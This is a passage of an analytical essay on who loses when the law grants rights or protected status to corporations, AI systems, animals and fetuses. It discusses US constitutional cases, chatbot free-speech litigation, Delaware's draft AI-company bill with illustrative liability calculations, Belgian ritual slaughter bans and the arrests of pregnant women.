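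Voters have arguably lost relative influence, because companies and wealthy donors can now buy more of it, sometimes through groups that do not disclose who funds them. This harm is real but hard to measure. No individual lost a right to speak or vote, and unions and small advocacy groups gained the same freedom as large companies.

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the right came from a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which protects a "person's" exercise of religion. Federal law generally defines "person" to include corporations. The family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with 23,000 employees, had religious objections to certain contraceptives that the company's health plan had to cover. The Court held that protecting the company's religious exercise protected the family's, and exempted the company from covering those contraceptives.

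The people who could lose from this ruling were female employees, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that it put the owners' beliefs above their needs. The majority replied that insurers could pay for the contraceptives separately, as they already did for religious nonprofits, and the government extended that arrangement to companies like Hobby Lobby in 2015. The women's coverage therefore depended on officials creating and keeping the arrangement. But Congress could change the result by amending the 1993 act, whereas it could not undo *Citizens United* by statute.

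### Did corporations displace Black Americans?

A count of Supreme Court cases provides striking evidence that corporate rights harmed people. In *The Fourteenth amendment and the states*, Collins (1912) set out to identify every Fourteenth Amendment case the Court had heard since 1868. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*, there were 604, of which 312 concerned corporations and only 28 concerned the rights of Black Americans.

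The review adds that Black litigants lost most of their cases while corporations won most of theirs. The claim about corporations is doubtful, because Charles Warren, a lawyer who studied the Court's record in 1913, found that the Court had upheld the great majority of state laws challenged under the amendment. Even so, businesses had become the main users of an amendment meant for freed people. Collins (1911), in *The Fourteenth Amendment and the Negro Race Question*, had concluded that a Black American "must look to his State for protection", which in the South meant relying on the government that was segregating him.

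In *The Long History of Corporate Rights*, Winkler (2018) sees reason to suspect that corporate claims crowded out those of minorities and women. If so, there should be some mechanism by which a corporate victory made a Black litigant's defeat more likely.

Competition for the justices' time is an unlikely explanation for the low number of cases from Black litigants. The Court then had to hear most appeals from people who claimed that a state had violated their constitutional rights, so a railroad's case could delay a Black litigant's case but not replace it. Other explanations are that lawsuits were expensive, that Black litigants in the South risked violence, and that each defeat gave the next person less reason to try.

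The timing also counts against displacement. In 1873 white attackers killed dozens of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, after a disputed election. Federal prosecutors convicted three of the attackers, but in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876) the Supreme Court threw out the convictions, partly because the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states and not private individuals. This ruling, one of the most damaging of the period, came ten years before *Santa Clara*.

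Corporations already had rights under the Fourteenth Amendment when the Supreme Court decided *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896. Homer Plessy was challenging a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. The Court had precedents that could help him. In 1880 it had struck down a West Virginia law that kept Black men off juries, and in 1886 it had ruled for a Chinese laundry owner against San Francisco officials who refused permits to almost all Chinese applicants. The railway company shared Plessy's interest in ending the law because it did not want to pay for extra carriages, and it cooperated in arranging his arrest. Seven of the eight justices who took part still upheld segregation.

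Atkinson suggests a subtler form of displacement, in which treating shareholders and Chinese labourers alike encouraged judges to see equality as identical treatment, whatever each group's power. She argues that this made the amendment less useful against long-standing inequality. Her argument may help explain why courts later resisted measures that favoured disadvantaged groups. It doesn't explain *Plessy* very well, since a judge who insisted on ignoring race would have struck down the Louisiana law, as Justice John Marshall Harlan argued in his dissent.

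Judges sometimes treated corporations' and Black Americans' claims to rights alike. Roger Taney, who wrote the *Dred Scott* opinion, was also among the firmest opponents of corporate rights. Black Americans began to win major cases in the mid-twentieth century, when, Winkler finds, courts also first gave corporations rights of personal liberty. Black Americans would probably have won little more before 1912 if corporations had won less. The same justices could favour business and tolerate white supremacy without one causing the other.

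### Who benefits from free speech rulings

Displacement is more plausible today, because the Supreme Court now chooses most of its cases and hears far fewer than it once did. Coates tested for it in cases on the First Amendment freedoms of speech, the press and assembly. He identified 423 such cases in a public database of decisions from 1946 to 2014, classified the parties as businesses, individuals or others, and recorded who won.

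Coates draws his dividing line at *Virginia Pharmacy*, a 1976 case in which a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader overturned a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. Companies then used the new protection for advertising to challenge other regulations. The table gives Coates's figures and the number of wins per year calculated from them.

| Supreme Court free speech cases | Before *Virginia Pharmacy* | After |
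|---|---|---|
| Cases per year involving a business | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Cases per year involving an individual | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Share won by businesses | 20% | 55% |
| Share won by individuals | 41% | 55% |
| Wins per year for businesses | About 0.3 | About 1.2 |
| Wins per year for individuals | About 1.8 | About 2.0 |

Individuals won slightly more cases each year than before, even as businesses caught up with them in court. Business cases rose by 0.7 a year and individual cases fell by the same amount, which is consistent with businesses displacing individuals, but the figures do not establish that any individual's appeal failed because a company's took its place.

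Coates acknowledges that the cases the justices choose may not represent disputes in general, and that success rates tend towards 50% because parties settle the cases they expect to lose. He therefore also counted decisions by federal appeals courts, which must hear the cases brought to them. The number citing the Supreme Court's main 1980 ruling on advertising rose from 50 in 1980–84 to 79 in 2010–14.

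A legal win for a business can also protect people. Coates counts *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as a business case, although it protected four Black ministers as well as the newspaper from an Alabama official's libel suit over a civil rights advertisement. He more usefully distinguishes businesses that sell expression, such as publishers and film companies, from those that use it to sell something else. Before 1976, only businesses that sold expression had persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a law on free speech grounds. Drug companies and food producers have since used the First Amendment to challenge rules meant to protect their customers.

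For example, the Federal Trade Commission ordered POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, to back its claims about treating disease with at least two randomised trials. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that requiring two trials went too far. The company remained liable for misleading advertisements, but its customers lost some assurance that its health claims rested on solid evidence. The clearest losses in Coates's account are of this kind, where people have kept their own speech rights but lost some consumer protection regulation.

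### Rights that corporations won for others

Winkler calls corporations "first movers" in constitutional law because they can afford risky lawsuits and have a financial reason to bring them. Corporations won some of the earliest rulings enforcing the ban on unreasonable searches and the equal protection clause. Individuals later relied on the same principles to challenge school segregation and secure same-sex marriage.

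In *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), nine newspaper publishers challenged a 2% tax that Louisiana imposed on the advertising income of papers with large circulations. Most of those papers had criticised Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics. The Supreme Court struck down the tax as an attack on the free press. Readers of all political views benefited, because a state could no longer use a special tax to punish newspapers for their opinions.

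*NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) is stronger evidence, since individual members could hardly have brought the case themselves. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People was a nonprofit corporation. Alabama demanded the names of its members in the state, and a court fined it $100,000 for refusing. Members who sued under their own names would have revealed their membership and risked dismissal or violence. The Supreme Court recognised a freedom to associate in private and allowed the organisation to assert its members' rights, using reasoning similar to Marshall's in an 1809 ruling that helped a wealthy bank.

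The gains need the same test as the losses, because individuals might have won some of these rights anyway. A Black defendant won the jury case six years before *Santa Clara*. In 1931 Jay Near, the publisher of a small Minneapolis scandal sheet, established that a state could not shut down a newspaper for its past articles. But Near could not afford his appeal, and the publisher of the *Chicago Tribune* paid for it. Even where individuals could have made the same argument, corporations have often provided the money and a client that the authorities could not easily intimidate.

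Atkinson notes that today, when someone refuses to deal with a company because of its owner's race, the company may be the only party that can sue, because the contract would have been with the company. Abolishing every corporate right would therefore remove protections from people. Winkler points out that it would also let governments censor newspaper companies and take corporate property without compensation.

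### Is a chatbot's output speech?

AI companies have already claimed First Amendment protection for their products. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with its Character.AI chatbots. She argued that the product was defective and dangerous. The company replied that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source, so it covers chatbot output just as it covers corporate speech.

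In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) quotes her statement that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech". She did not rule that it was not speech, and she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the companies had agreed in principle to settle. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy), the agreement also included Character.AI's founders, and the defendants settled four other cases. The settlements spared the families a long trial and left the legal question open, since no higher court had reviewed it.

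Peter Salib, who co-wrote the proposal for AI economic rights, argues that AI output is not protected speech because nobody expresses themselves through it. A developer does not know what a chatbot will write in a particular conversation, so the reply isn't the developer's message. The user asked for the reply but did not compose it, and the AI system has no constitutional rights of its own. Salib worries that if courts treated all output as protected speech, many rules to prevent dangerous AI would have to pass the strictest constitutional test, because those rules must limit outputs such as instructions for making a weapon.

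The lawyer Corbin Barthold takes the opposite view in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), arguing that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that a government with power over what AI may say would be worse than the alternative. His case is strongest from the point of view of users. A state that banned chatbots from criticising its governor would restrict what people can learn, even if no human had written the criticism.

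Courts can take account of both arguments by protecting people's access to information without giving a chatbot every protection a human speaker has. A judge could strike down the ban on criticising the governor and still let a parent sue over a product that encouraged a child to commit suicide. Even human speakers can be liable for fraud, defamation and incitement. A broader ruling that treated nearly any safety rule for AI as censorship would be dangerous for the public.

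Other cases may settle more. A widow suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that free speech can't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In Minnesota, Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. In a post on his technology blog, Techdirt, Masnick condemned such apps but called the law far too broad. If he is right, legislators can protect victims with a narrower law.

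According to Quartz, Anthropic argues in its dispute with the Pentagon that forcing it to build tools it considers unethical would be compelled speech. The people behind the company are asserting their own objections, as Hobby Lobby's owners did, and the argument does not depend on Anthropic's AI model having rights.

### From corporations and animals to AI

Ehrett, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, thinks courts could extend personhood to AI by analogy with corporations or animals. The corporate route starts from the claim that a chatbot's output is its developer's speech. The AI would then share the company's protection. Ehrett describes this route as the most straightforward path to AI personhood in practice.

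He is right about the likely effect on people who want to sue or regulate a developer. But calling this AI personhood is misleading, because the company would hold the right and the AI would remain its property. A law denying AI systems personhood would not affect the company's claim.

The second route would give rights to the AI itself. Lawyers for the chimpanzees Kiko and Tommy argued in New York that the animals were persons because they were self-aware and could plan and communicate. Ehrett observes that AI systems seem to show many of the same abilities. The chimpanzees lost, but he warns that AI claims would have much more money behind them. If those claims succeeded, he expects that developers would speak for their AI systems in court and politics, and so gain power from rights meant to protect someone else.

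The history of corporate rights supports Ehrett's point about money, since companies lost many cases but could afford to keep suing until judges accepted a new argument. The history gives less support to the analogy, because judges extended corporate rights mostly by pointing to the people behind the corporation, and neither an AI system nor an animal has members whose rights it could claim. Courts have rejected attempts to name an AI as an inventor or author, although they relied on the wording of statutes that Congress could change.

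A company managed by an AI would be in a stronger position to claim rights than the AI itself. If the company had human owners, it could claim their rights, as other companies do. Without human owners, it could still argue that the public has a right to hear its speech. It might also be covered automatically by federal statutes that protect a "person", since the general definition of that word, which helped Hobby Lobby, includes companies. Although a state such as Delaware could create the company, only Congress could exclude it from that definition.

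## Losses left with an entity that cannot pay

A person can win a lawsuit and still go unpaid. When an owner runs a business through a separate entity that causes more harm than it can pay for, the people harmed usually bear the rest of the loss. Giving victims an AI to sue, which supporters of an AI status often cite as a benefit, helps only if the AI has money. Roman slaveholders could limit their own share of such losses, and company law now lets almost anyone who registers a business do the same.

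### The Roman peculium

A Roman slave could own nothing, but a master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, which might include money, goods and other slaves. The slave could trade with the fund, although it legally belonged to the master. Nobody could sue the slave, so the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits, let suppliers and lenders sue the master instead. The master owed at most what was in the fund, after deducting anything the slave owed him. If the fund held 10,000 sesterces, and the slave owed 4,000 to the master and 9,000 to a wine merchant, the merchant could recover only 6,000.

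Creditors could use other legal actions to reach the master's other property. A master owed the full amount if he had authorised the deal, or if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or ship and the deal was part of that job. If the slave had spent borrowed money on repairing the master's house, the master owed up to the value of the benefit he had received. A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund had to share the stock among the creditors in proportion to their claims, and could not pay himself first. The emperor Justinian's law textbook says that nobody who could claim the full amount would be foolish enough to sue for the fund, since he would have to prove that it existed and was large enough.

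A different rule covered theft and damage by a slave. The victim could demand compensation, but the master could limit his loss to the slave's value by handing over the slave instead of paying, unless he had known about the wrong and could have prevented it.

Early Roman law had given the wine merchant no claim, so the peculium was a gain for people who traded with slaves. They were still worse off than if they had dealt with the master in person. The merchant could prepare for this by asking for the master's authorisation or charging more, but someone whose barn the slave had burned down had no chance to do either.

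### Limited liability and its exceptions

The usual argument for limited liability is that it encourages people to invest. Few people would buy shares in a railway if they could lose their homes when it failed. Shareholders would also have to monitor each other, because creditors would pursue the richest. With limited liability, they can put small sums into many companies and leave the management to others. Banks and large suppliers can protect themselves by charging higher interest or demanding a personal guarantee.

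This reasoning is weaker for a company with one controlling owner, since there are no scattered investors to reassure. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still upheld limited liability for such an owner in *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon held all but six of his company's 20,007 shares, and his family held the rest.

The reasoning is weakest for accident victims, who never agreed to any terms. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay for the harm their companies cause, in proportion to their holdings. Until 1931 California held shareholders proportionally liable for company debts in general, and businesses there still raised capital.

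There is good evidence that limited liability can increase harm as well as leave it uncompensated. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) studied a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to other subsidiaries. They seem to have done so by spending less on pollution controls rather than by producing more. Because the study has a comparison group, it is stronger evidence of causation than most of the historical evidence on legal statuses.

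Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means they disregard the separate entity and make its owners pay. They usually require proof that the owner treated the company as a mere instrument and that treating the two as separate would allow a fraud or injustice. The results are hard to predict. In 1985 the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel described piercing as "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

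In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. According to the complaint, the taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable, reasoning that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. The courts later let an amended complaint go ahead.

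An AI company can run out of money without any special legal status. Character Technologies, which had agreed to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit over its chatbots, was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026. State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Delaware and other states had filed a notice in the bankruptcy case about the company's safety and privacy practices. People with claims against a bankrupt company often need another defendant that can pay, such as Google in Garcia's case.

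### Delaware's AI company

More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), so its company law matters far beyond the state. After legislators passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to plan a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can test a product under relaxed rules. This led to a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November (Quinn, 2026), but legislators were expected to consider it after they return in January (WHYY, *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*).

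The draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, a juridical person that is separate from its owner and can sue and be sued. An AI agent would manage the company. Under Section 81-102, the agent is a "person" only where that word refers to the manager. The agent could therefore act for the company, but the draft gives it no property or claims of its own.

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. Under section 81-201, one AIC may not be the member of another, so AICs cannot form a direct chain. Roman law allowed a similar chain, because a slave's peculium could include another slave with a peculium. The draft's wording would not clearly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that owned a second AIC. It also does not stop one parent company from owning many AICs.

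Section 81-103 would make it easier to prove a case against an AIC. Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and a company could otherwise argue that software knows and intends nothing. Similarly, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. The draft presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can work out from its training and abilities, and that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. These presumptions do not apply to the AIC's owner.

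To be "adequately capitalised", an AIC must be able to continue in business, have sufficient capital for what it does, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The draft leaves the minimum for the Secretary of State to set.

Section 81-303 makes the AIC, not its member, responsible for the AIC's debts. If the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred, a claim that it was the member's instrument or agent is not enough to make the member liable. The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it knew or should have known that it was allowing business outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Wilful" here also covers a violation that the person should have recognised as illegal.

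Under Roman law, a master who put a slave in charge of a shop owed the shop's debts in full, whereas a company that puts an AI agent in charge of an AIC would limit what it owes.

### The rules of the sandbox

At first, AICs could operate only in a 30-month sandbox, and each test could last up to 24 months. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or people they designate, would choose the participants. Applicants would have to show that they could switch off the AI agent. Officials could suspend a test immediately if it broke the law or harmed the state's residents.

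Applicants could also ask for exemptions from state rules and licensing requirements. The agency responsible for a rule could refuse the exemption, and criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Nobody could appeal against the committee's decision to admit an applicant. Banking is the only lawful business the draft excludes. When Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, answered "fair enough" but did not believe any company would try it.

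The protections in the sandbox are mostly for an AIC's business partners. An AIC could test its product only with "counterparties", a term the draft limits to organisations. Read literally, this would bar it from selling to individual consumers during the test. Before dealing with counterparties, it would have to disclose that the test is temporary, that the state does not endorse it and that liability is limited. The committee would also have to check that the plan protects counterparties if the test fails. Applicants would have to describe the risks to everyone else, but the draft requires no notice to bystanders and no finding that the plan protects them.

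Records that participants give to officials would be confidential, but officials could share them with other agencies, and state and federal law enforcers could use them in court. An injured person suing privately would have to seek the company's own records. Participants would have to keep those for only two years after leaving the sandbox, although some victims could sue for up to three years after a dissolved AIC publishes a notice inviting claims.

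### The dispute over the bill

John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, made the main public case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that AI agents will do business whether or not governments approve, and that a ban would drive them offshore and out of reach of any court. An AIC, they say, would give victims a defendant with capital, a log of its actions and a human or corporate owner on record.

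Their premise has some support. Quinn describes an AI agent called Luna that has managed a small shop in San Francisco since April 2026 and hires employees. Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Delaware sets no minimum capital for ordinary limited liability companies, so someone harmed by a company run by AI might be better off if it were an AIC.

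But a business that now uses an AI agent directly is liable for its debts with everything it owns. If it moved the same work into an AIC, its customers and neighbours could usually claim only against the AIC. Whether the bill helps victims therefore depends on which businesses would use AICs.

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive for joining the sandbox was the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. WHYY quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as saying "We're not trying to shield liability"; she said the aim was to define where it lands. Both descriptions are accurate, because placing liability on the AIC largely removes it from the owner. In the same report, the law professor Christopher Bruner objected that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm AICs might cause. Another law professor, David Hoffman, worried about "outsourcing liability" and called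 the idea "a solution in search of a problem".

Delaware also has a financial interest in the plan. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that she would help run the sandbox and that her co-author's company is building it. Her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai.

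TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* reports that James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 asking for documents about the plan. According to Le Fil IA's summary of the letter in *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), Comer argued that AICs would help their human owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by AI. He also feared that hidden interests were using state AI projects to shape regulation against their competitors. His concern about liability is fair when a well-funded parent company moves its risks into a small AIC, but less convincing when the owner already has an ordinary company with no capital requirement.

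### Who pays for a $20 million fire?

Suppose an AIC operates a warehouse robot that starts a fire. Call the harm *H*, the company's capital *K* and its insurance *I*. Assume that the AIC is clearly liable and has no other debts. The most that victims can recover from it is

min(*H*, *K* + *I*),

which means their loss or the money available, whichever is smaller. If *H* is $20 million, *K* is $1 million and *I* is zero, victims recover $1 million, or 5%, and bear the other $19 million themselves. The $1 million is only an illustration, since Delaware has not set a minimum. The lack of insurance is realistic, because the draft would let an AIC buy insurance but would not require it.

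Now suppose the business has grown to twenty robots and $20 million in capital. A single company could pay for the fire in full. But if the owner divides the business into twenty AICs, each with one robot and $1 million, victims can again recover only $1 million, even though no money has left the business.

| Arrangement | Harm | Victims recover from AICs | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AIC with $1 million | $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
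| One AIC with $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| Twenty AICs with $1 million each; one starts the fire | $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| Twenty AICs with $1 million each; each causes $1 million of harm | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| Twenty AICs with $50,000 each; one starts the fire | $20 million | $50,000 | 0.25% |

Victims lose the most from splitting when a single accident is large compared with the capital of one company. A high enough fixed minimum for each AIC would rule out the last case, but not the third. The economist Claudio Zucca argues that AI makes splitting much easier because an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An owner could put a few machines in each entity and still keep most of the protection. In Delaware's sandbox, each product would need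 its own application, so the committee could notice and refuse an obvious split. That check would disappear if legislators later made AICs permanently available without the committee's review.

These figures exclude anything victims can collect from the member. If that amount is *M*, their maximum recovery becomes min(*H*, *K* + *I* + *M*). Besides its exceptions for fraud, wilful violations and business outside the stated purpose, the Delaware draft leaves several other ways to collect from the member.

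A member remains liable for its own conduct, so victims could sue it for negligently choosing or testing the robot. They could also argue that $1 million was never enough capital for a business that could start a $20 million fire. If a court agreed, the member would no longer be protected from the argument that the AIC was its instrument or agent, but victims would still have to win that argument.

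The most powerful route is the member's duty, under sections 81-402 and 81-403, to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised. The AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. After the fire, the AIC has $20 million in liabilities and $1 million in assets. Read literally, the sections would require the member to contribute at least $19 million to cover the gap, plus enough to restore the minimum capital, which would leave almost no limited liability.

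But section 81-303 provides that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The member could also dissolve the AIC after the fire and argue that there was no longer a company to keep capitalised. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. Jenkins (2026) mentions in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the protection they expect. The top-up duty is one reason it might not. Victims could not rely on the duty until a court had decided what it meant, and some would accept a small settlement rather than wait.

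Even if the member's duty is clear, victims can recover from it only what it can pay. The sandbox is open only to organisations, so the member could be a subsidiary with its own limited liability. It would have to prove that it was adequately capitalised when it applied, but the draft does not expressly require it to stay that way. If the subsidiary had $500,000 left after the fire, the victims would recover $1.5 million in total, however rich its parent company was.

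The draft also requires the AIC to reimburse the member for many liabilities that result from membership, but not for breaches of the member's duties of loyalty and care to the AIC or for improper payments out of it. Under this wording, a member that had paid some victims could reclaim the money from the fund that other victims were relying on.

### One defect in many companies

If the twenty robots fail independently, a single company can use the capital behind all of them to pay for one fire. But if they all run on the same AI model, one defect could cause twenty fires at once and $400 million in harm. Twenty AICs with $1 million each would pay $20 million in total, or 5% of the harm. A single company with $20 million would pay the same amount, because it would have no unaffected robots whose capital could cover the other fires.

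Zucca concludes that when companies share a model's defects, its developer is the most important party to influence, because it can fix the fault for all of them at once. He finds that developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause under present liability rules. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells the right to the repayments to investors. Because the bank may then have little reason to lend carefully, lenders commonly have to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca calculates that AI developers would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using their models cannot pay. A developer would have to bear the full harm if nobody can observe how much work it puts into safety.

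People harmed by AI are also worse off than investors in securities, who at least choose what to buy and can demand a lower price for riskier ones.

Requiring each company to hold more capital may do little about rare disasters. Some insurance rules require enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving the year. A shared failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year can fall outside that standard. A company that makes such a failure less likely may save little or nothing, because it would not have had the money to pay for the harm anyway. Zucca instead proposes adding up the liabilities of entities under common control, making developers pay for defects in their models, and requiring them to hold the capital to do so.

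His analysis concerns incentives and does not measure how often AI systems fail together, but it identifies a weakness in the Delaware draft, which sets capital requirements for AICs and their members but none for the developer of the model they use. The draft does not shield an outside developer from liability, so victims of a shared failure could still sue the developer under ordinary law. They would have to show that the model was defective or the developer careless, and the presumptions about what an AI agent knew and intended would not establish either.

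## New protected interests that limit people's freedom: animals, the unborn and rivers

People can lose freedom when a legislature or court decides to protect the interests of an animal, a fetus or a river. Somebody then has a new duty towards it, and judges have to weigh that duty against rights that people already had.

A law can limit people's freedom to protect an entity that is not a legal person. In 1800 an English carter had the liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to flog his own horse. Parliament could end that liberty by imposing a duty on carters, without giving horses any rights. Who can enforce the duty, and with what punishment, matters more to the people affected than whether lawyers call the horse a right-holder.

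### Animal welfare law

In 1822 the British Parliament passed one of the first national laws against cruelty to animals, usually called Martin's Act after Richard Martin, the Irish MP who proposed it. Anyone, including the owner, who "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treated a horse, donkey, cow or sheep faced a fine of between ten shillings and five pounds, and up to three months in prison for not paying. Enforcement depended on people willing to go to a magistrate. Martin brought many of the early cases himself, and in 1824 he helped found a society, now the RSPCA, that paid inspectors to look for offenders.

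Animal welfare law still works in much the same way. An animal's owner may sell it, breed it and have it killed for food, and the usual ban on "unnecessary" suffering allows the pain that ordinary farming causes.

Newer laws in the EU, France and Britain recognise animals as sentient but leave them as property and give them no right to bring a court case. Since 2009 the EU's main treaty has called animals "sentient beings" and required governments to pay full regard to their welfare, while respecting customs, including religious rites. France's Civil Code has described animals as living and sentient since 2015, but it applies property law to them except where protective laws provide otherwise. A British law of 2022 created a committee that reports on whether ministers have considered the effects of their policies on animals. Ministers must respond to Parliament but need not change the policy.

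Most people lose little from such laws because few want to be cruel to animals. Farmers who face higher costs have votes and lobbyists to defend their interests. The burden is more serious when a law restricts a practice that a minority regards as a religious obligation.

### Belgium's slaughter bans

European slaughterhouses usually stun animals unconscious before cutting their throats. Jewish and Muslim rules require that an animal be healthy when slaughtered and die from loss of blood, and many believers think stunning breaks those rules. A Belgian law of 1986 therefore required stunning but exempted religious slaughter. Belgium's regions took over animal welfare policy in 2014, and two of the three, Flanders and Wallonia, abolished the exemption from 2019.

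The rules that replaced it, described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), require religious slaughterers to use reversible stunning, such as an electric shock from which the animal would recover if nobody cut its throat. This technique was not ready for cattle, so Flanders let slaughterers stun them immediately after the cut. Offenders face up to five years in prison in Flanders and three in Wallonia. The Flemish Parliament passed its ban with no votes against, although the state council that advises on Belgian legislation had found earlier versions disproportionate.

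Muslim and Jewish groups asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the bans, and it referred questions about EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court's *Judgment in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België and Others* (2020) allowed the Flemish rule, against the advice of its Advocate General. The judges accepted that the rule limited religious freedom, but held that it left the essence of that freedom intact because it changed one step of the ritual and did not prohibit ritual slaughter as such.

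The judges also found the limit necessary and proportionate. Scientists agreed that stunning an animal before slaughter is the best way to reduce its suffering, and Flemish legislators had relied on research showing that a stunned animal still bleeds out. Believers could still buy meat from abroad. EU countries disagreed about ritual slaughter, so the judges left each country wide discretion. They added that courts may consider the growing importance people attach to animal welfare.

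The opponents then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU. According to Law & Religion UK's *Ritual slaughter again* (2024), they complained that the bans stopped them from slaughtering as their religions required and made halal and kosher meat difficult, if not impossible, to obtain. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict religious practice only for certain aims, and animal welfare is not on the list. In 2024 the judges treated animal welfare for the first time as part of "public morals", which is on the list. They found no violation, partly because Belgian legislators had looked for a compromise and two other courts had already reviewed the bans.

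Verniers (2024), in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, calls the judgment a landmark with significant implications for animal welfare. The judgment's reasoning is more troubling for minorities. The Strasbourg court counted animals' interests only because people care about them, and "public morals" will usually mean the majority's morals, which human rights are supposed to protect everyone else from. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Unkindest Cut of All?* criticises the court's "unwillingness to engage properly" with Europe's guarantees of religious freedom.

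The opponents also compared themselves with hunters and anglers, whom the bans exempt. The Luxembourg judges replied that nobody can hunt an animal that is already stunned. This explains why a stunning rule can't apply to hunting, but not why legislators trying to prevent avoidable suffering would allow hunting for sport. Defenders of the bans can answer that a partial reform is better than none, and that an animal feels the cut whatever the reason for it. The point about imports is also weaker than it looks, because every other EU country has the same discretion as Belgium, and each new ban would leave believers with fewer places to buy from.

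The legal status of animals helped to justify the bans but did not require them. Brussels, the third region, was under the same treaty and still had its exemption when the Strasbourg court ruled. Swiss voters banned slaughter without stunning in 1893, long before any treaty described animals as sentient. Antisemitism played a large part in the campaign for that ban. People can support such bans out of sincere concern for animals, hostility to a minority, or both.

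### Arrests and forced treatment during pregnancy

A Belgian slaughterer can obey the law by giving up the trade, but a pregnant woman can't separate herself from her fetus, so an official who takes charge of the fetus also takes charge of her. In the 1990s a Wisconsin court ordered the detention of a fetus because a doctor suspected that the woman carrying it was using cocaine. The court acknowledged that this would "by necessity result in the detention of the unborn child's mother". The state's highest court later rejected this use of child protection law, but legislators then passed a statute that permitted it.

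*Arrests of and Forced Interventions on Pregnant Women in the United States* (Paltrow and Flavin, 2013) describes this case and 412 others between 1973 and 2005 in which officials deprived a woman of her physical liberty, or tried to, and would not have done so if she had not been pregnant. Paltrow and Flavin searched legal, medical and news databases, and believe they missed many cases. In 84% of the cases, the woman had allegedly used an illegal drug. About two-thirds of the records mention no harm to the fetus or baby. Of the women whose race was known, 52% were African American, and 71% of all the women were poor enough to qualify for a publicly funded lawyer.

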